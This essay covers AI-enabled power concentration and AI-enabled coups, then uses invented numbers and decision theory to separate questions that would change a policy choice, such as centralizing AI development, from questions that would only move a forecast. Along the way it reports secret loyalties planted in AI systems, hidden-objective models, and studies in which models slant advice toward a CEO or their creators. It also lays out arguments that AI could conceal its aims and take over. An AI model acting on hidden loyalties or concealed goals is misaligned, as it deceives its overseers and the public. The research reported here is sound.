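# Which uncertainties about AI and concentrated power should change what we do, and which change only the forecast

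## What is AI-enabled power concentration, and what choices does it present?

Power concentration means that a very small group makes the important decisions and nobody else can effectively check them. Mild forms of it are old. Some AI researchers worry about an extreme form, which would arise if control over advanced AI gave a handful of people the labour, military force and command of information that rulers have always needed many others to provide. *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's profile for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes the end point as a few people making all of the important decisions about the future. The world is a long way from that today. No country earns more than a quarter of world output, no company earns as much as 1%, and over two billion people live in electoral democracies.

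Other definitions differ slightly. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, also require that the group severely disempower most people and that the result become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A junta that collapsed after two years would not qualify. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous nonplus (2026), instead defines it as fewer than 25 people controlling humanity's future. Readers therefore need to check that two forecasts of power concentration are about the same event before comparing them.

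The argument that AI could do this starts with labour. Large undertakings have so far needed large workforces, which can refuse to do the work. 80,000 Hours points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Whoever runs such an enterprise has to persuade those people that the work is at least acceptable. Someone who could run it with AI systems instead would not have to persuade a workforce.

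Access to the best systems would probably be uneven, too. If AI systems became able to do AI research by themselves, the first developer with such systems might set off an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, and pull far ahead of its competitors. A lead is the gap, in time or capability, between the most capable developer and the next. Leads have been short so far. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within a few months of one another, but thought the situation would become extremely precarious in an intelligence explosion.

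### Three routes

80,000 Hours describes three ways an advantage in AI could turn into political power. The most direct is a power grab, in which someone uses AI to seize control of an existing institution such as a government, an army or a leading company.

Economic forces could produce a similar result without anyone seizing power. A democratic government has selfish reasons to look after its citizens, since healthy and contented people work, pay taxes and seldom rebel. If AI companies came to provide most of the government's revenue, those reasons would disappear. Elections might continue while the government mostly served the companies. In a more extreme variant, one country or company grows richer than the rest of the world combined. According to 80,000 Hours, that actor would have to start with more than half of world output, give up gains from trade and keep its technology from spreading.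 No country is close to producing half of world output.

The third route is interference with what people can know, which 80,000 Hours calls epistemic interference. Most people would want to stop a small group from taking control, so the group benefits if others cannot see what is happening or cannot coordinate. Secrecy about AI capabilities, the speed of events, and persuasion campaigns tailored to individual legislators would all help the group. AI advisers might also subtly favour the companies that built them. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) offers a faint early sign of this, finding that some AI systems play down controversies about their own creators. Epistemic interference is the least studied of the three routes, and 80,000 Hours doubts that it could lead to extreme concentration on its own.

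The experts 80,000 Hours consulted disagree about which route matters most, and the routes reinforce one another. In the profile's main illustration, a fictional company called Apex AI takes three of the nine seats on a council that runs all American AI development. Apex also supplies the council's AI advisers, whose advice subtly favours Apex. Within a few years, its executives could seize the council outright but don't need to.

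### Coups without supporters

In an AI-enabled coup, a person or small group seizes power using AI in place of the human supporters that coups used to need. Those supporters' contribution is easiest to see in ordinary coups. Tom Davidson describes two kinds in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. In a military coup, officers take over abruptly. In an executive coup, a sitting leader removes the checks on the office one by one, as happened in Venezuela.

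Davidson borrows an account of military coups from the scholar Naunihal Singh. Soldiers want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so a small force can succeed if it convinces the rest of the army that it has already won. This is why plotters seize the radio station. Just 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967. Mature democracies almost never have military coups, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

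*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar for the research institute Forethought, describes three ways AI could remove that protection.

**AI workforces loyal to one leader.** Here, an AI system is loyal to someone if its training makes it put that person's instructions or interests first. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army hurriedly buys robots to replace its soldiers during a standoff with a rival power. The robots are trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody has settled which takes priority, so in some circumstances they will carry out an illegal order that a human soldier might have refused.

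A much milder version of this loyalty may already occur without anyone intending it. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight AI models whether a fictional company should fund or cut various investments. Across 5,757 trials, they varied two sentences in the instructions, which told the model whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. Some of the cuts would raise short-term income, and the chief executive's bonus depended on that income reaching a target. For these cuts, models reporting to the chief executive recommended cutting 8.1 percentage points more of the budget when the company was about to miss the target narrowly than when it was about to clear it. For models reporting to the auditor, the difference was 4.3 points.

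The gap is small and statistically marginal, and three of the eight models showed no significant tilt towards the chief executive. The result was clearer in a follow-up on four of the models, which responded more strongly when the bonus belonged to their own supervisor than when it belonged to another executive. Slanting investment advice is very different from helping with a coup, but every model had been instructed to be objective.

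A system with a **secret loyalty** appears to serve the institution that uses it while working for someone else. In Forethought's example, a chief executive has replaced the company's engineers with obedient AI systems. The executive orders them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which builds it into the generation after that, until their descendants are running military equipment. Researchers have already trained models with hidden objectives, though so far these have been crude and easy to detect. Whether detection will keep up is uncertain. It depends partly on how far the company's AI is ahead of its auditors' AI, because auditors with much weaker AI may miss a hidden loyalty. Davidson suggests in the AXRP interview that compromising 10% of systems might be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a crisis.

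**Exclusive access to the strongest systems.** A company might build a model with superhuman hacking ability and reasonably decide not to release it. The chief executive could then demand unrestricted use of it, citing security or productivity, and use it to take control of autonomous weapons the army has already deployed. A head of government could gain a similar advantage from an AI strategist far better than anything the opposition, the courts or the press could consult.

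The mechanisms strengthen one another. Forethought combines all three in a story about Project Prometheus, a government programme that brings frontier AI development under a single authority. Its director replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and has those systems plant a secret loyalty in everything they build. He escapes detection because no outside body has AI good enough to find the loyalty, and the military then deploys the systems that carry it.

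No coup of this kind has happened. The scenarios all assume AI that outperforms the best human experts at things like strategy, cyber offence and weapons design. The two loyalty mechanisms also require governments and armies to deploy AI widely, whereas exclusive access can be dangerous without that. A successful coup would be a large step towards extreme power concentration, above all in a country that led the world in AI, but it would not be enough on its own, since no single government makes all the important decisions today. Few writers have worked through these scenarios. Hadshar wrote the 80,000 Hours profile and co-wrote the coup report, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

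### Human power and AI takeover

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control against human wishes, whereas people end up in charge in every outcome described so far. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* gives the usual argument that this could happen, which is that a capable system with almost any long-term goals has reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Developers cannot yet reliably determine what goals a system ends up with. One can imagine hundreds of millions of copies of one model doing much of the world's work while concealing aims that nobody meant to give them.

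The line between the two outcomes is blurred. A would-be dictator might stage a coup with AI systems that only seem obedient, and Forethought expects that such a coup could succeed at first, before the systems seized power for themselves. People could also lose control without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states have served human interests largely because they needed human participation, and that people could gradually lose their influence as AI replaces them. That process might leave a few humans in power, or none.

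The distinction still matters for policy, because reducing one danger can leave the other unchanged or even increase it. Alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend for them, is the main defence against AI takeover. By itself, it does nothing to stop a coup by the people whose intentions the systems follow, and it would make AI more dependable for carrying one out. nonplus's estimate of about a 23% chance of extreme power concentration assumes that alignment has been solved. It is also unclear which outcome would be worse. Davidson leans towards human takeover in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, partly because the sort of person who would seize the world might well be vengeful or sadistic.

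### The choices, and what they turn on

This debate involves three choices. One is whether a country or alliance should do all its frontier AI development in a centralized project, meaning a single organization usually directed by government, or leave the work to many developers. People are already publicly debating related questions. In October 2026, the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for the government to take over the AI companies in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. Adam Thierer had argued the opposite in June of that year in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*. Forethought advises governments to avoid centralizing unless they must do so to reduce other risks.

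Developers also choose whether to release a model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work. They can keep the weights closed and sell access to the model, or release them as open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify. According to CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures*, a set of scenarios from a European think tank, open weights prevent power concentration but require strong defences against misuse.

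The last choice is whether to check the government's power or the companies'. In September 2026, the White House and the leading AI companies signed a voluntary agreement. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to impose sanctions. Tougher government oversight would fill that gap, but it would also give more leverage over AI to officials who might abuse it.

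To make progress on questions like these, it helps to find their cruxes, the questions whose answers would change someone's conclusion. The term comes from "double crux", a technique for resolving disagreements that the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) taught at its workshops and that *Double crux* (Sabien, 2017) describes. Two people who disagree about school uniforms, for instance, look for an underlying question whose answer would change either person's mind, such as whether uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge each other by their clothes. CFAR also advised people to argue about actions rather than beliefs where they could.

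That advice matters here because "how likely is it?" and "what should be done?" can have different cruxes. The works cited above don't make this point directly, but it follows from a warning by 80,000 Hours that government oversight of AI companies could make a company power grab harder and a government one easier. Suppose, using invented numbers, that company leaders have an 8% chance of seizing power and government leaders a 2% chance, that only one of them can succeed, and that either outcome would be equally bad. If new oversight halved the first figure and raised the second by half, the total risk would fall from 10% to 7%. If the starting figures were swapped, the total would still be 10% without oversight, but the same oversight would raise it to 13%, so the better choice would change even though the forecast hadn't. If the original figures were instead doubled, to 16% and 4%, the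 forecast would rise to 20%, but oversight would still help, reducing the total to 14%. That doubling would matter a great deal to a forecaster, but it would change the decision about oversight only if the policy had drawbacks large enough to make it worth adopting at 20% and not at 10%.

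## How can one tell a question that changes the decision from one that changes only the forecast?

The oversight example depended on whether one option stayed ahead of the other when the figures changed. Decision analysts, who study how to choose well under uncertainty, have a general version of that test. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the need for it with nuclear waste. Past studies identified three possible sites for a repository in Switzerland, and experts compared them partly by the chance that erosion would expose the repository within the next million years. Many uncertain factors affect that chance. Some might shift it substantially without changing which site is best, while others might affect it less but be more likely to change the choice. Straub and colleagues would focus further analysis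 on the factors that could change the choice.

A question about AI and power is a probability-relevant crux if its answer would move the headline probability a lot, meaning the overall estimated chance that extreme power concentration happens. It is a decision-relevant crux if at least one possible answer would change which action is best. Some questions are both, so we can't tell whether a question matters to the decision just from knowing that it moves the forecast.

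### What an answer is worth

Decision analysts measure how much a question matters to a choice by its value of information, the expected gain from choosing after learning the answer instead of before. Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) discusses this alongside opportunity loss, which is how far an action falls short of the one the decision-maker would have chosen knowing the truth. Perfect information removes that loss, so its value equals the opportunity loss the decision-maker currently expects.

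Ronald Howard's 1966 article *Information Value Theory* approached the same quantity by considering how much a decision-maker should pay an imaginary clairvoyant to remove an uncertainty. Howard explained that the price depends on the consequences of the decision as well as the probabilities, whereas Claude Shannon's information theory measures uncertainty without regard to what depends on it.

For a single question, the formula is:

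> Value of information = E[max over actions of expected value given the answer] − max over actions of expected value now

E[…] is the probability-weighted average over the possible answers. The first term is the average of the expected values of the best action under each answer. The second term is the expected value of the best action given what the decision-maker knows today.

For a lone decision-maker, the value of learning the answer is never negative, because they can always disregard it and do what they were going to do anyway. If the same action would be best whatever the answer, learning it wouldn't improve the decision, so its value is zero, however surprising it is. But an answer can do harm when other people also act on it. If a published study showed that a lasting lead in AI was achievable, rival developers might race for it, and everyone could end up worse off than if the study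 had never been done.

The formula also assumes that the answer is certain, free and immediate. Real studies are less reliable, cost money and delay the decision, so the result is an upper limit on what a study could be worth.

Forecasters often want to know instead how far an answer would move a probability. The simplest measure is the expected absolute change, which is the average distance the probability would move in either direction. Another is the expected reduction in variance. For an event with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and falls to zero as the event becomes certain or impossible. Entropy, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), follows a similar curve and is measured in bits. A particular answer can increase variance or entropy by moving the probability closer to 50%, but neither can rise on average over all the possible answers. Studies that score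 forecasting questions about AI have used such measures.

None of these measures refers to an action or to how good its results would be, so none can show by itself whether a question matters to a choice. *Information Systems in Management Science* recounts a 1979 example in which Andrew Vazsonyi similarly showed that removing more uncertainty does not necessarily make information more valuable.

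### One project or many, in invented numbers

A small example about whether to centralize AI development shows the difference. All of its numbers are invented. Harm is the chance of AI takeover plus the chance of extreme power concentration, in percentage points. Adding the two chances treats the outcomes as equally bad and assumes they can't both happen.

With many developers, the chance of takeover is 10% and the chance of concentration is 25%, for a total of 35 points. A centralized project reduces the chance of takeover to 6%, perhaps because it can stop to test its systems without a competitor overtaking it. But it raises the chance of concentration to 35%, for a total of 41 points. On present information, having many developers is better by 6 points.

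Now consider two questions that a government might try to answer before choosing.

**Question A** is whether the leading developer will gain a large and lasting lead. The odds are even. If the answer is yes, concentration risk rises by 15 points under both options, to 50 with many developers and 56 with the centralized project. If it is no, the risk falls by 15 points under both, to 20 and 26. Having many developers is 6 points less risky either way, so learning the answer is worth nothing to the government.

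**Question B, the checks question,** is whether courts, legislators and auditors could restrain a centralized project. The chance of a yes is 30%. The project's concentration risk is 21% if the checks would hold and 41% if they wouldn't, which averages to the original 35%. Its total harm is then 27 or 47 points, compared with 35 for many developers. Only a yes would change the choice, and it would reduce the expected harm by 8 points. The value of the answer is therefore 0.3 × (35 − 27) = 2.4 points.

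To get a headline probability, a forecaster also has to guess which option the government will choose. If the forecaster puts the chance of centralization at 20%, the headline probability is 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 35%, or 27%.

| | Lead question (A) | Checks question (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Headline probability after a yes | 42% | 24.2% |
| Headline probability after a no | 12% | 28.2% |
| Expected absolute change | 15 points | 1.68 points |
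| Expected reduction in variance | 0.0225 | 0.0003 |
| Expected reduction in entropy | 0.086 bits | 0.001 bits |
| Best choice after a yes | Many developers | Centralized project |
| Best choice after a no | Many developers | Many developers |
| Value of information | 0 | 2.4 points |

The lead question is about nine times as important as the checks question by expected absolute change, and nearly seventy times as important by variance or entropy. But only the checks question could give the government a reason to act differently.

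The checks question barely moves the headline forecast because the forecaster doubts that the government will centralize at all. An answer about a centralized project therefore counts for only a fifth of its full size. If we judge questions by how much they move the headline forecast, a question about an option that people expect to reject will look minor, even if its answer would be a good reason to choose that option.

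### What the zero depends on

The lead question scored zero because we assumed a lasting lead added the same risk to both options. That assumption may be wrong. If one of many developers pulled far ahead, the others might no longer be able to restrain it, whereas a centralized project has no domestic competitors to begin with. Suppose a yes adds 20 points of risk to the many-developers option but only 10 to the centralized project, and a no removes the same amounts. After a yes, the risk is 55 points with many developers and 51 with a centralized project, so the government should centralize. The lead question is now worth half of that 4-point difference, or 2 points. The answer moves the headline to 45% or 9%, only modestly further than before.

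A question matters to a decision between two options if an answer to it could change which one is better. An answer that makes both options much worse by the same amount changes the forecast but not the decision.

Whether a question changes the decision also depends on which options are being considered. Suppose we add a third option to the original version of the lead question. It keeps many developers but imposes safeguards that cut concentration risk by 40% and have drawbacks equivalent to 12 points of harm. On present information, this option comes to 37 points, slightly worse than the 35 for many developers without safeguards. But the safeguards would reduce the total from 50 points to 46 if there will be a lasting lead, and raise it from 20 to 28 if there won't. Answering the lead question is now worth 2 points, because the government would impose the safeguards only if it learned there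 would be a lasting lead. The answer still wouldn't affect whether to centralize. Because relevance depends on the options, calling a question irrelevant to policy in general would require checking every policy it might affect.

The forecaster's measures are exactly right for at least one kind of decision. Straub and colleagues show that information value agrees with a standard measure of explained variance when the decision-maker has to pick a number and the loss grows with the square of the error. Forecasters who publish a probability are often in this situation. The Brier score, a common way to grade them, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For someone deciding only what probability to publish, the lead question is worth nearly seventy times as much as the checks question. It would be a mistake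 for a government deciding something else to use that ranking.

Straub and colleagues note that two answers together can be worth more or less than the sum of their separate values. Suppose the checks on a centralized project would hold only if courts were willing to rule against it and auditors could see what it was doing. Each condition has a 50% chance of being met, independently of the other. The project's concentration risk is 23% if both are met and 39% otherwise, so it still averages 35%. Learning that the courts are willing would lower the project's expected harm to 37 points, which is still worse than the other option's 35, so that answer alone is worth nothing. The same is true of the auditors. If both answers are yes, the project's expected harm is only 29 points, 6 fewer than the other option's. There is a one in four chance of that, so learning both answers is worth 1.5 points.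 Discarding each question that has no value on its own can therefore discard a pair that would change the decision.

### What analysts found in real decisions

Invented numbers can show that the two kinds of measure may disagree, but not whether they do in practice. Some evidence comes from medicine, where decision models contain many uncertain inputs, such as survival rates and the risks of surgery. Analysts routinely vary these inputs to see how the recommendation changes, which is called sensitivity analysis. They commonly measure how close an input is to the value that would change the recommendation, how widely the results vary, or how likely the recommendation is to change.

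Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, revisited three published problems and compared information value with methods based only on how likely an input is to change the decision. They concluded that these methods, both older ones and newer ones based on entropy, can dramatically overstate how much an input matters. The methods ignore how much the payoff changes when the decision changes, and that difference is often small.

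*A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis* (Felli and Hazen, 1999) shows the size of the discrepancy by re-examining a 1987 study of treatments for cancer of the pyriform sinus, a part of the throat. In that study, surgery followed by radiation had the highest expected benefit, at 108 quality-adjusted weeks of survival, where a week in poor health counts as less than a full week. The 1987 analysts judged the choice of treatment sensitive to five inputs. They thought it quite sensitive to how much combining the treatments improves disease-free survival, and somewhat sensitive to the risk of dying in surgery, the chance of disease-free survival after surgery, and the quality of life after each treatment.

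Felli and Hazen turned the ranges and comments in the 1987 study into probability distributions and used simulation to estimate the information values. Perfect knowledge of any one of the five inputs was worth less than 1.2% of the 108 weeks, or about nine days. The most valuable input was the chance of disease-free survival after radiation alone. The original analysts had not flagged it, and none of the sensitivity tests that Felli and Hazen list from the 1987 study had varied it.

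Knowing all the inputs was worth 6.07 weeks, or 5.6% of the total. Knowing the most valuable pair, the chance of disease-free survival after radiation and the quality of life after it, was worth 3.3%. Felli and Hazen thought the problem was sensitive to its inputs as a whole but were unsure whether even this pair mattered enough.

These are a handful of medical problems chosen by researchers who were advocating the method, and the distributions in the cancer case were partly guesswork. Felli and Hazen also left the decision-maker to judge how many weeks would be significant. Still, the reason for the tendency to overstate isn't specific to medicine. When an estimate lies close to the point where the recommendation changes, a small change can move it across, but the two options are almost equally good there, so choosing the wrong one does little harm. Felli and Hazen express this by splitting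 the value of information into two factors, the probability that the best option changes and the average gain when it does. For the checks question in the AI example, these are 30% and 8 points.

The usual way of finding cruxes, asking people what would change their minds, is therefore likely to turn up some questions on which they could easily switch sides but switching would make little difference. The value of information on such a question can be very small, even though the answer could change the decision.

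Straub and colleagues give a similar example from engineering, an illustrative choice among three protection systems that cost €13 million, €15 million and €17 million. The expected damage is €5.31 million with the cheapest, €0.84 million with the middle one and €0.12 million with the most expensive, so the middle system has the lowest total of cost and expected damage. One uncertain input is how much damage results when a load exceeds a system's capacity. Expected damage under every option is proportional to this input, and its standard deviation is a third of its mean, so it matters a good deal to a forecast of damage. Yet knowing it perfectly would be worth only about €2,000, compared with €920,000 for knowing everything that analysts could in principle find out. The published averages imply that the input would have to be less than half its expected value, or almost 2.8 times as large,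 before another system became the best choice.

Learning the strength of the cheapest system was worth €459,000 in that example, more than learning any other single quantity. Like the checks question, that uncertainty concerned an option the decision-maker would otherwise have rejected. Learning a parameter that described typical loads was slightly more likely to change the decision (37% against 36%) but was worth only €336,000.

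Straub and colleagues also warn that some valuable information can't be learned before the choice is made. Knowing the highest load that the system would ever face would be worth €1.88 million, about twice as much as knowing all the learnable inputs together, but that load depends on chance, so no amount of study could reveal it in advance. Some questions about AI and power also seem impossible to answer in time. Nobody today can learn much about the character of whoever will be running a project in ten years, whereas lawyers can investigate how well the law currently protects the project's auditors. Both questions might change the choice, but researchers can make much progress only on the one about auditors.

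### Choosing without agreed probabilities

One objection is that nobody has the probabilities the formula needs. Analysts can estimate surgical risks from patient records, but there are no records of AI-enabled coups. *Information Systems in Management Science* calls the definition of information value straightforward and its application to real situations "extremely difficult, if not impossible". Rough guesses don't solve the problem. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999) point out in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* that the result depends on the prior, the probability distribution that represents what one currently believes. An overconfident prior can make a valuable question look worthless by excluding the answers that would change the choice.

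The objection is a good one against precise figures like 2.4 points, but it is much weaker against the basic test of whether any answer would change the choice. Answering the original question about a lasting lead was worth nothing at even odds, and it would be worth nothing if the chance of such a lead were 1% or 99%, because the same option is best after either answer. People can see this without agreeing on the odds, as long as they agree on how a lead would affect each option.

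When an answer could change the choice, it is often enough to find the break-even point, the value of an uncertain quantity at which two actions are equally good. Doctors have used this approach for decades. In *Two Dimension Threshold Model for Medical Decision Making*, Edgell, McCabe and LaJoie write that full decision models are often too complicated and time-consuming for clinical practice, and they call a simpler method from Pauker and Kassirer an elegant solution. That method finds how likely a disease has to be before treatment does more good than harm. The doctor then only has to judge whether the patient's chance of having the disease is above or below that threshold.

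The calculation needs two quantities, the gain from acting if the condition holds and the loss from acting if it doesn't:

> Break-even probability = loss ÷ (loss + gain)

In the AI example, centralizing is 8 points better than having many developers if the checks on the project would hold, and 12 points worse if they would fail. The break-even probability that the checks would hold is therefore 12 ÷ (12 + 8), or 60%. An optimist who puts that probability at 50% and a pessimist who puts it at 10% should both prefer many developers, so they don't need to resolve their disagreement to decide. A third person who puts it at 80% should prefer centralizing. Their disagreement with the other two affects the decision, so it is worth looking for evidence about whether the checks would hold.

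The value of an answer also depends on how likely a person already thinks it is that the checks would hold. Below the break-even point of 60%, the value is 8 points times that chance. Above 60%, it is 12 points times the chance that they would fail. The value peaks at 4.8 points at the break-even point and shrinks as a person becomes more confident in either direction. Someone at 30% and someone at 80% would make opposite choices, but the answer would be worth 2.4 points to each, so they could still agree to fund the same study. If the chance can only be narrowed to between 20% and 50%, the answer is worth between 1.6 and 4 points, which may be precise enough to decide whether to commission the study.

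The method also works if there is a second unknown, such as how much takeover risk a centralized project would remove. If it removed none, the checks would need at least an 80% chance of holding for the project to break even. If it removed 4 of the 10 points, as in the original figures, they would need 60%. If it removed all 10, they would still need 30%. So someone who accepts the other figures and puts the chance at 20% can reject the project without estimating its effect on takeover risk.

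Disagreements about values have break-even points too. The example counted AI takeover and extreme power concentration as equally bad. On the original figures, a centralized project reduces the chance of takeover by 4 percentage points and increases the chance of concentration by 10, so it would be the better choice for anyone who considered takeover more than two and a half times as bad as concentration. No forecast could settle that disagreement, but people can work out whether they weigh takeover heavily enough to favor the project.

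The 60% break-even point depends on the gain of 8 points and the loss of 12, which come from invented estimates of risk. When people dispute such estimates, an analyst has to repeat the calculation over the range they consider plausible. If the break-even point then runs from 20% to 90%, it will settle few arguments.

It does help show how good the evidence would have to be. Suppose a government that starts at 30% can commission an expert review of whether the checks would hold, and the review is right 80% of the time whichever answer is true. A favourable review would raise the government's estimate to about 63%, just past the break-even point. The review would be worth only 0.24 points, a tenth of the value of a certain answer. If it were right 75% of the time, a favourable result would raise the estimate to only 56%. The government would then stick with many developers whatever the review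 found, so the review would be worth nothing. On these figures, a review must be right more than about 78% of the time to affect the choice.

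## Which questions move the probability most, and do they also change the choice?

Those calculations used invented risks. A few people have published real estimates, all of them personal judgements, and the events they cover differ.

In an interview in Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Tom Davidson guessed that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States in the next 30 years was "10% or something". Without AI, he would have said around 2%, based on existing political trends. When asked about the next five years, he gave no figure, but he thought there was a risk over that period only because AI might take over AI research and set off an intelligence explosion.

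The 23% estimate from nonplus concerns control of humanity's future, while Davidson's figure concerns a coup in one country, so the difference between them isn't only a matter of pessimism. A coup in Washington might leave other powerful countries independent, and a few people might come to control the future through economic dominance without a coup.

A forum post, *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, gives a still higher estimate, a more than 50% chance that the current path leads by default to stable autocracy. It relies on the author's simulation, and the author expects to be wrong in specific ways, so it is better evidence of how widely opinions range than of the risk. 80,000 Hours gives no number but calls the probability high enough to be very concerning.

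### Scoring questions by how far they move a forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to measure which questions would move estimates of AI risk. Its two studies concern human extinction and the collapse of civilization, but the method would also work for concentrated power.

For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records of predicting events. The interviewees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change their estimate a lot. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each question was to be answered yes, and how a yes or a no would change their own forecast of extinction.

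McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. One of the highest-scoring questions, which is closely related to power, was whether AI systems in some country would, for instance, freeze the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year, or stop 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

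The score works like this:

> Score = [P(yes) × D(yes) + P(no) × D(no)] ÷ H

P(yes) and P(no) are the chances of each answer. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the forecast after an answer differs from the forecast before it. If the forecast moves from p to q, then D = q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p)). H is the entropy of the original forecast, which is how much the forecaster would gain from learning the outcome.

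The score is the share of a forecaster's uncertainty that the answer would remove on average. Suppose someone's forecast is 25%, and they think a question has a 20% chance of being answered yes. A yes would lower their forecast to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. This question scores about 5%, which is high for this study. The top question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and society responding badly, scored 6.34%.

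McCaslin and colleagues define "value of information" as the improvement in a forecast's expected log score, a way of grading forecasts that heavily penalizes confident mistakes. This captures the information's value to a forecaster, but the formula doesn't include policies, so it doesn't measure whether the information would change which policy to choose.

Applied to the earlier example, it would give the original lead question a score of about 10%, higher than anything in McCaslin and colleagues' comparison, even though that question is worth nothing to the government. The checks question, worth 2.4 points, would score about 0.15%, which is within the range of the best five popular platform questions (0.13% to 0.28%).

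In the institute's other study, 22 people who disagreed about AI risk spent eight weeks in 2023 trying to find out why. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the median "concerned" participant initially put the chance that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 at 25%, and ended at 20%. The median skeptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%.

Participants looked for questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and could narrow their disagreement, and the researchers estimated how much of it each answer would remove. One of the best questions was whether METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would find that the models could operate autonomously and resist being shut down. On average, the answer would close about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. The two sides would also learn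 most from largely different questions. Concerned participants would learn most from questions about alignment, and skeptics from questions about lethal technologies or demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways.

Nearly all of the disagreement remained after eight weeks of argument, even with the best near-term questions anyone could think of. How much that matters depends on whether the participants' different estimates lead them to favor different policies. One skeptic thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. The two groups' median estimates for that outcome were 1% and 32%, so for this skeptic, at least, most of the gap had no bearing on policy.

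These are small studies of unusually hard predictions, and most of the questions have not resolved yet. McCaslin and colleagues note that their forecasters made some judgements very quickly.

### Do forecasts change decisions?

In 2026, critics questioned whether funders should spend so much on forecasting. One objected that forecasting organizations report influencing a policy without showing that the influence did any good.

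Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute, agreed that saying so wasn't enough. He replied that the institute had informed AI companies' policies for handling more capable models and had advised senior US national security officials, but that most of the details were confidential. His clearest public example was modest. The institute had helped persuade a large philanthropic funder to pay for better benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. Its forecasters had predicted that AI would soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks, and had found that progress on them explained little of the disagreement about AI's effects. The same funder had paid for both of the studies above.

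Rosenberg's private examples of influence don't settle much, because outsiders can't assess them. More usefully, he said that in his experience decision-makers often get the most from conditional policy forecasts, such as how far a particular safeguard would reduce a risk, and that prediction markets are bad at producing these.

Researchers could adapt the institute's method to the choice about centralization by asking for two probabilities of extreme power concentration after each answer instead of one: one if governments centralize AI development and one if they don't. If forecasters also estimated takeover risk in the same way, researchers could calculate what an answer is worth to the government. This would roughly double the work for the forecasters, who already found the original task difficult.

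### What drives the risk

Davidson names the developments that would move his estimate. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, he says the most important thing to watch is probably AI's ability to do AI research. Perhaps 1,000 top researchers drive progress in algorithms today. Automation might replace them with millions of AI researchers, which would bring abilities in hacking, strategy and weapons design sooner.

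He also expects military automation to eventually drive much of the risk, and competition between countries to make armies adopt it surprisingly early. He thinks AI that replaces people matters more than AI that assists them, because a leader still depends on the officials and soldiers it assists. Finally, he worries that the US is doing little to regulate AI companies and is failing to constrain the president.

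News about any of these could move the forecast a long way. It would also change the choice between many developers and a centralized project only if it raised the estimated risk of one more than the other. Davidson's account and others like it suggest some answers, though he doesn't frame the matter that way.

A LessWrong post, *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, describes the replacement of human labour as the main driver of the risk and says it would shift power even in a world with several strong developers. Workers and soldiers would lose their bargaining power regardless of how many companies owned the machines. If we learned that AI would replace most workers within ten years instead of forty, we should expect more concentration whether there were one strong developer or several. That is a reason to think harder about taxes and ownership, but not obviously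 a reason to centralize AI development or to avoid centralizing it.

Military automation looks similar. An army of robots that obeys only the head of state is dangerous whether one company or five supplied the software. Faster adoption makes it more urgent to decide whom the robots should obey, and Davidson wants AI companies to write safeguards against misuse into their terms for selling to governments. The speed of adoption matters much less for deciding how many AI companies there should be. But a centralized project would probably work more closely with the government, so the extra risk might not be exactly equal in the two cases.

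The automation of AI research is different because it could determine how many serious developers there are. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson says that a developer that has automated research might be the only one with the very best system for perhaps a year, even though several had looked competitive shortly before. Its leader could divert 1% of its computing power to planning a seizure of power, which Davidson compares to having a million smart, hard-working people working on the plan.

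### When a large lead changes the choice

Answering the original question about whether one developer would gain a lasting lead could not change the choice, because such a lead added the same risk to both options. But developers with similar abilities can expose one another's misconduct and compete for customers by offering better access. If one pulled far ahead, the country would lose those checks and have something close to an unplanned centralized project.

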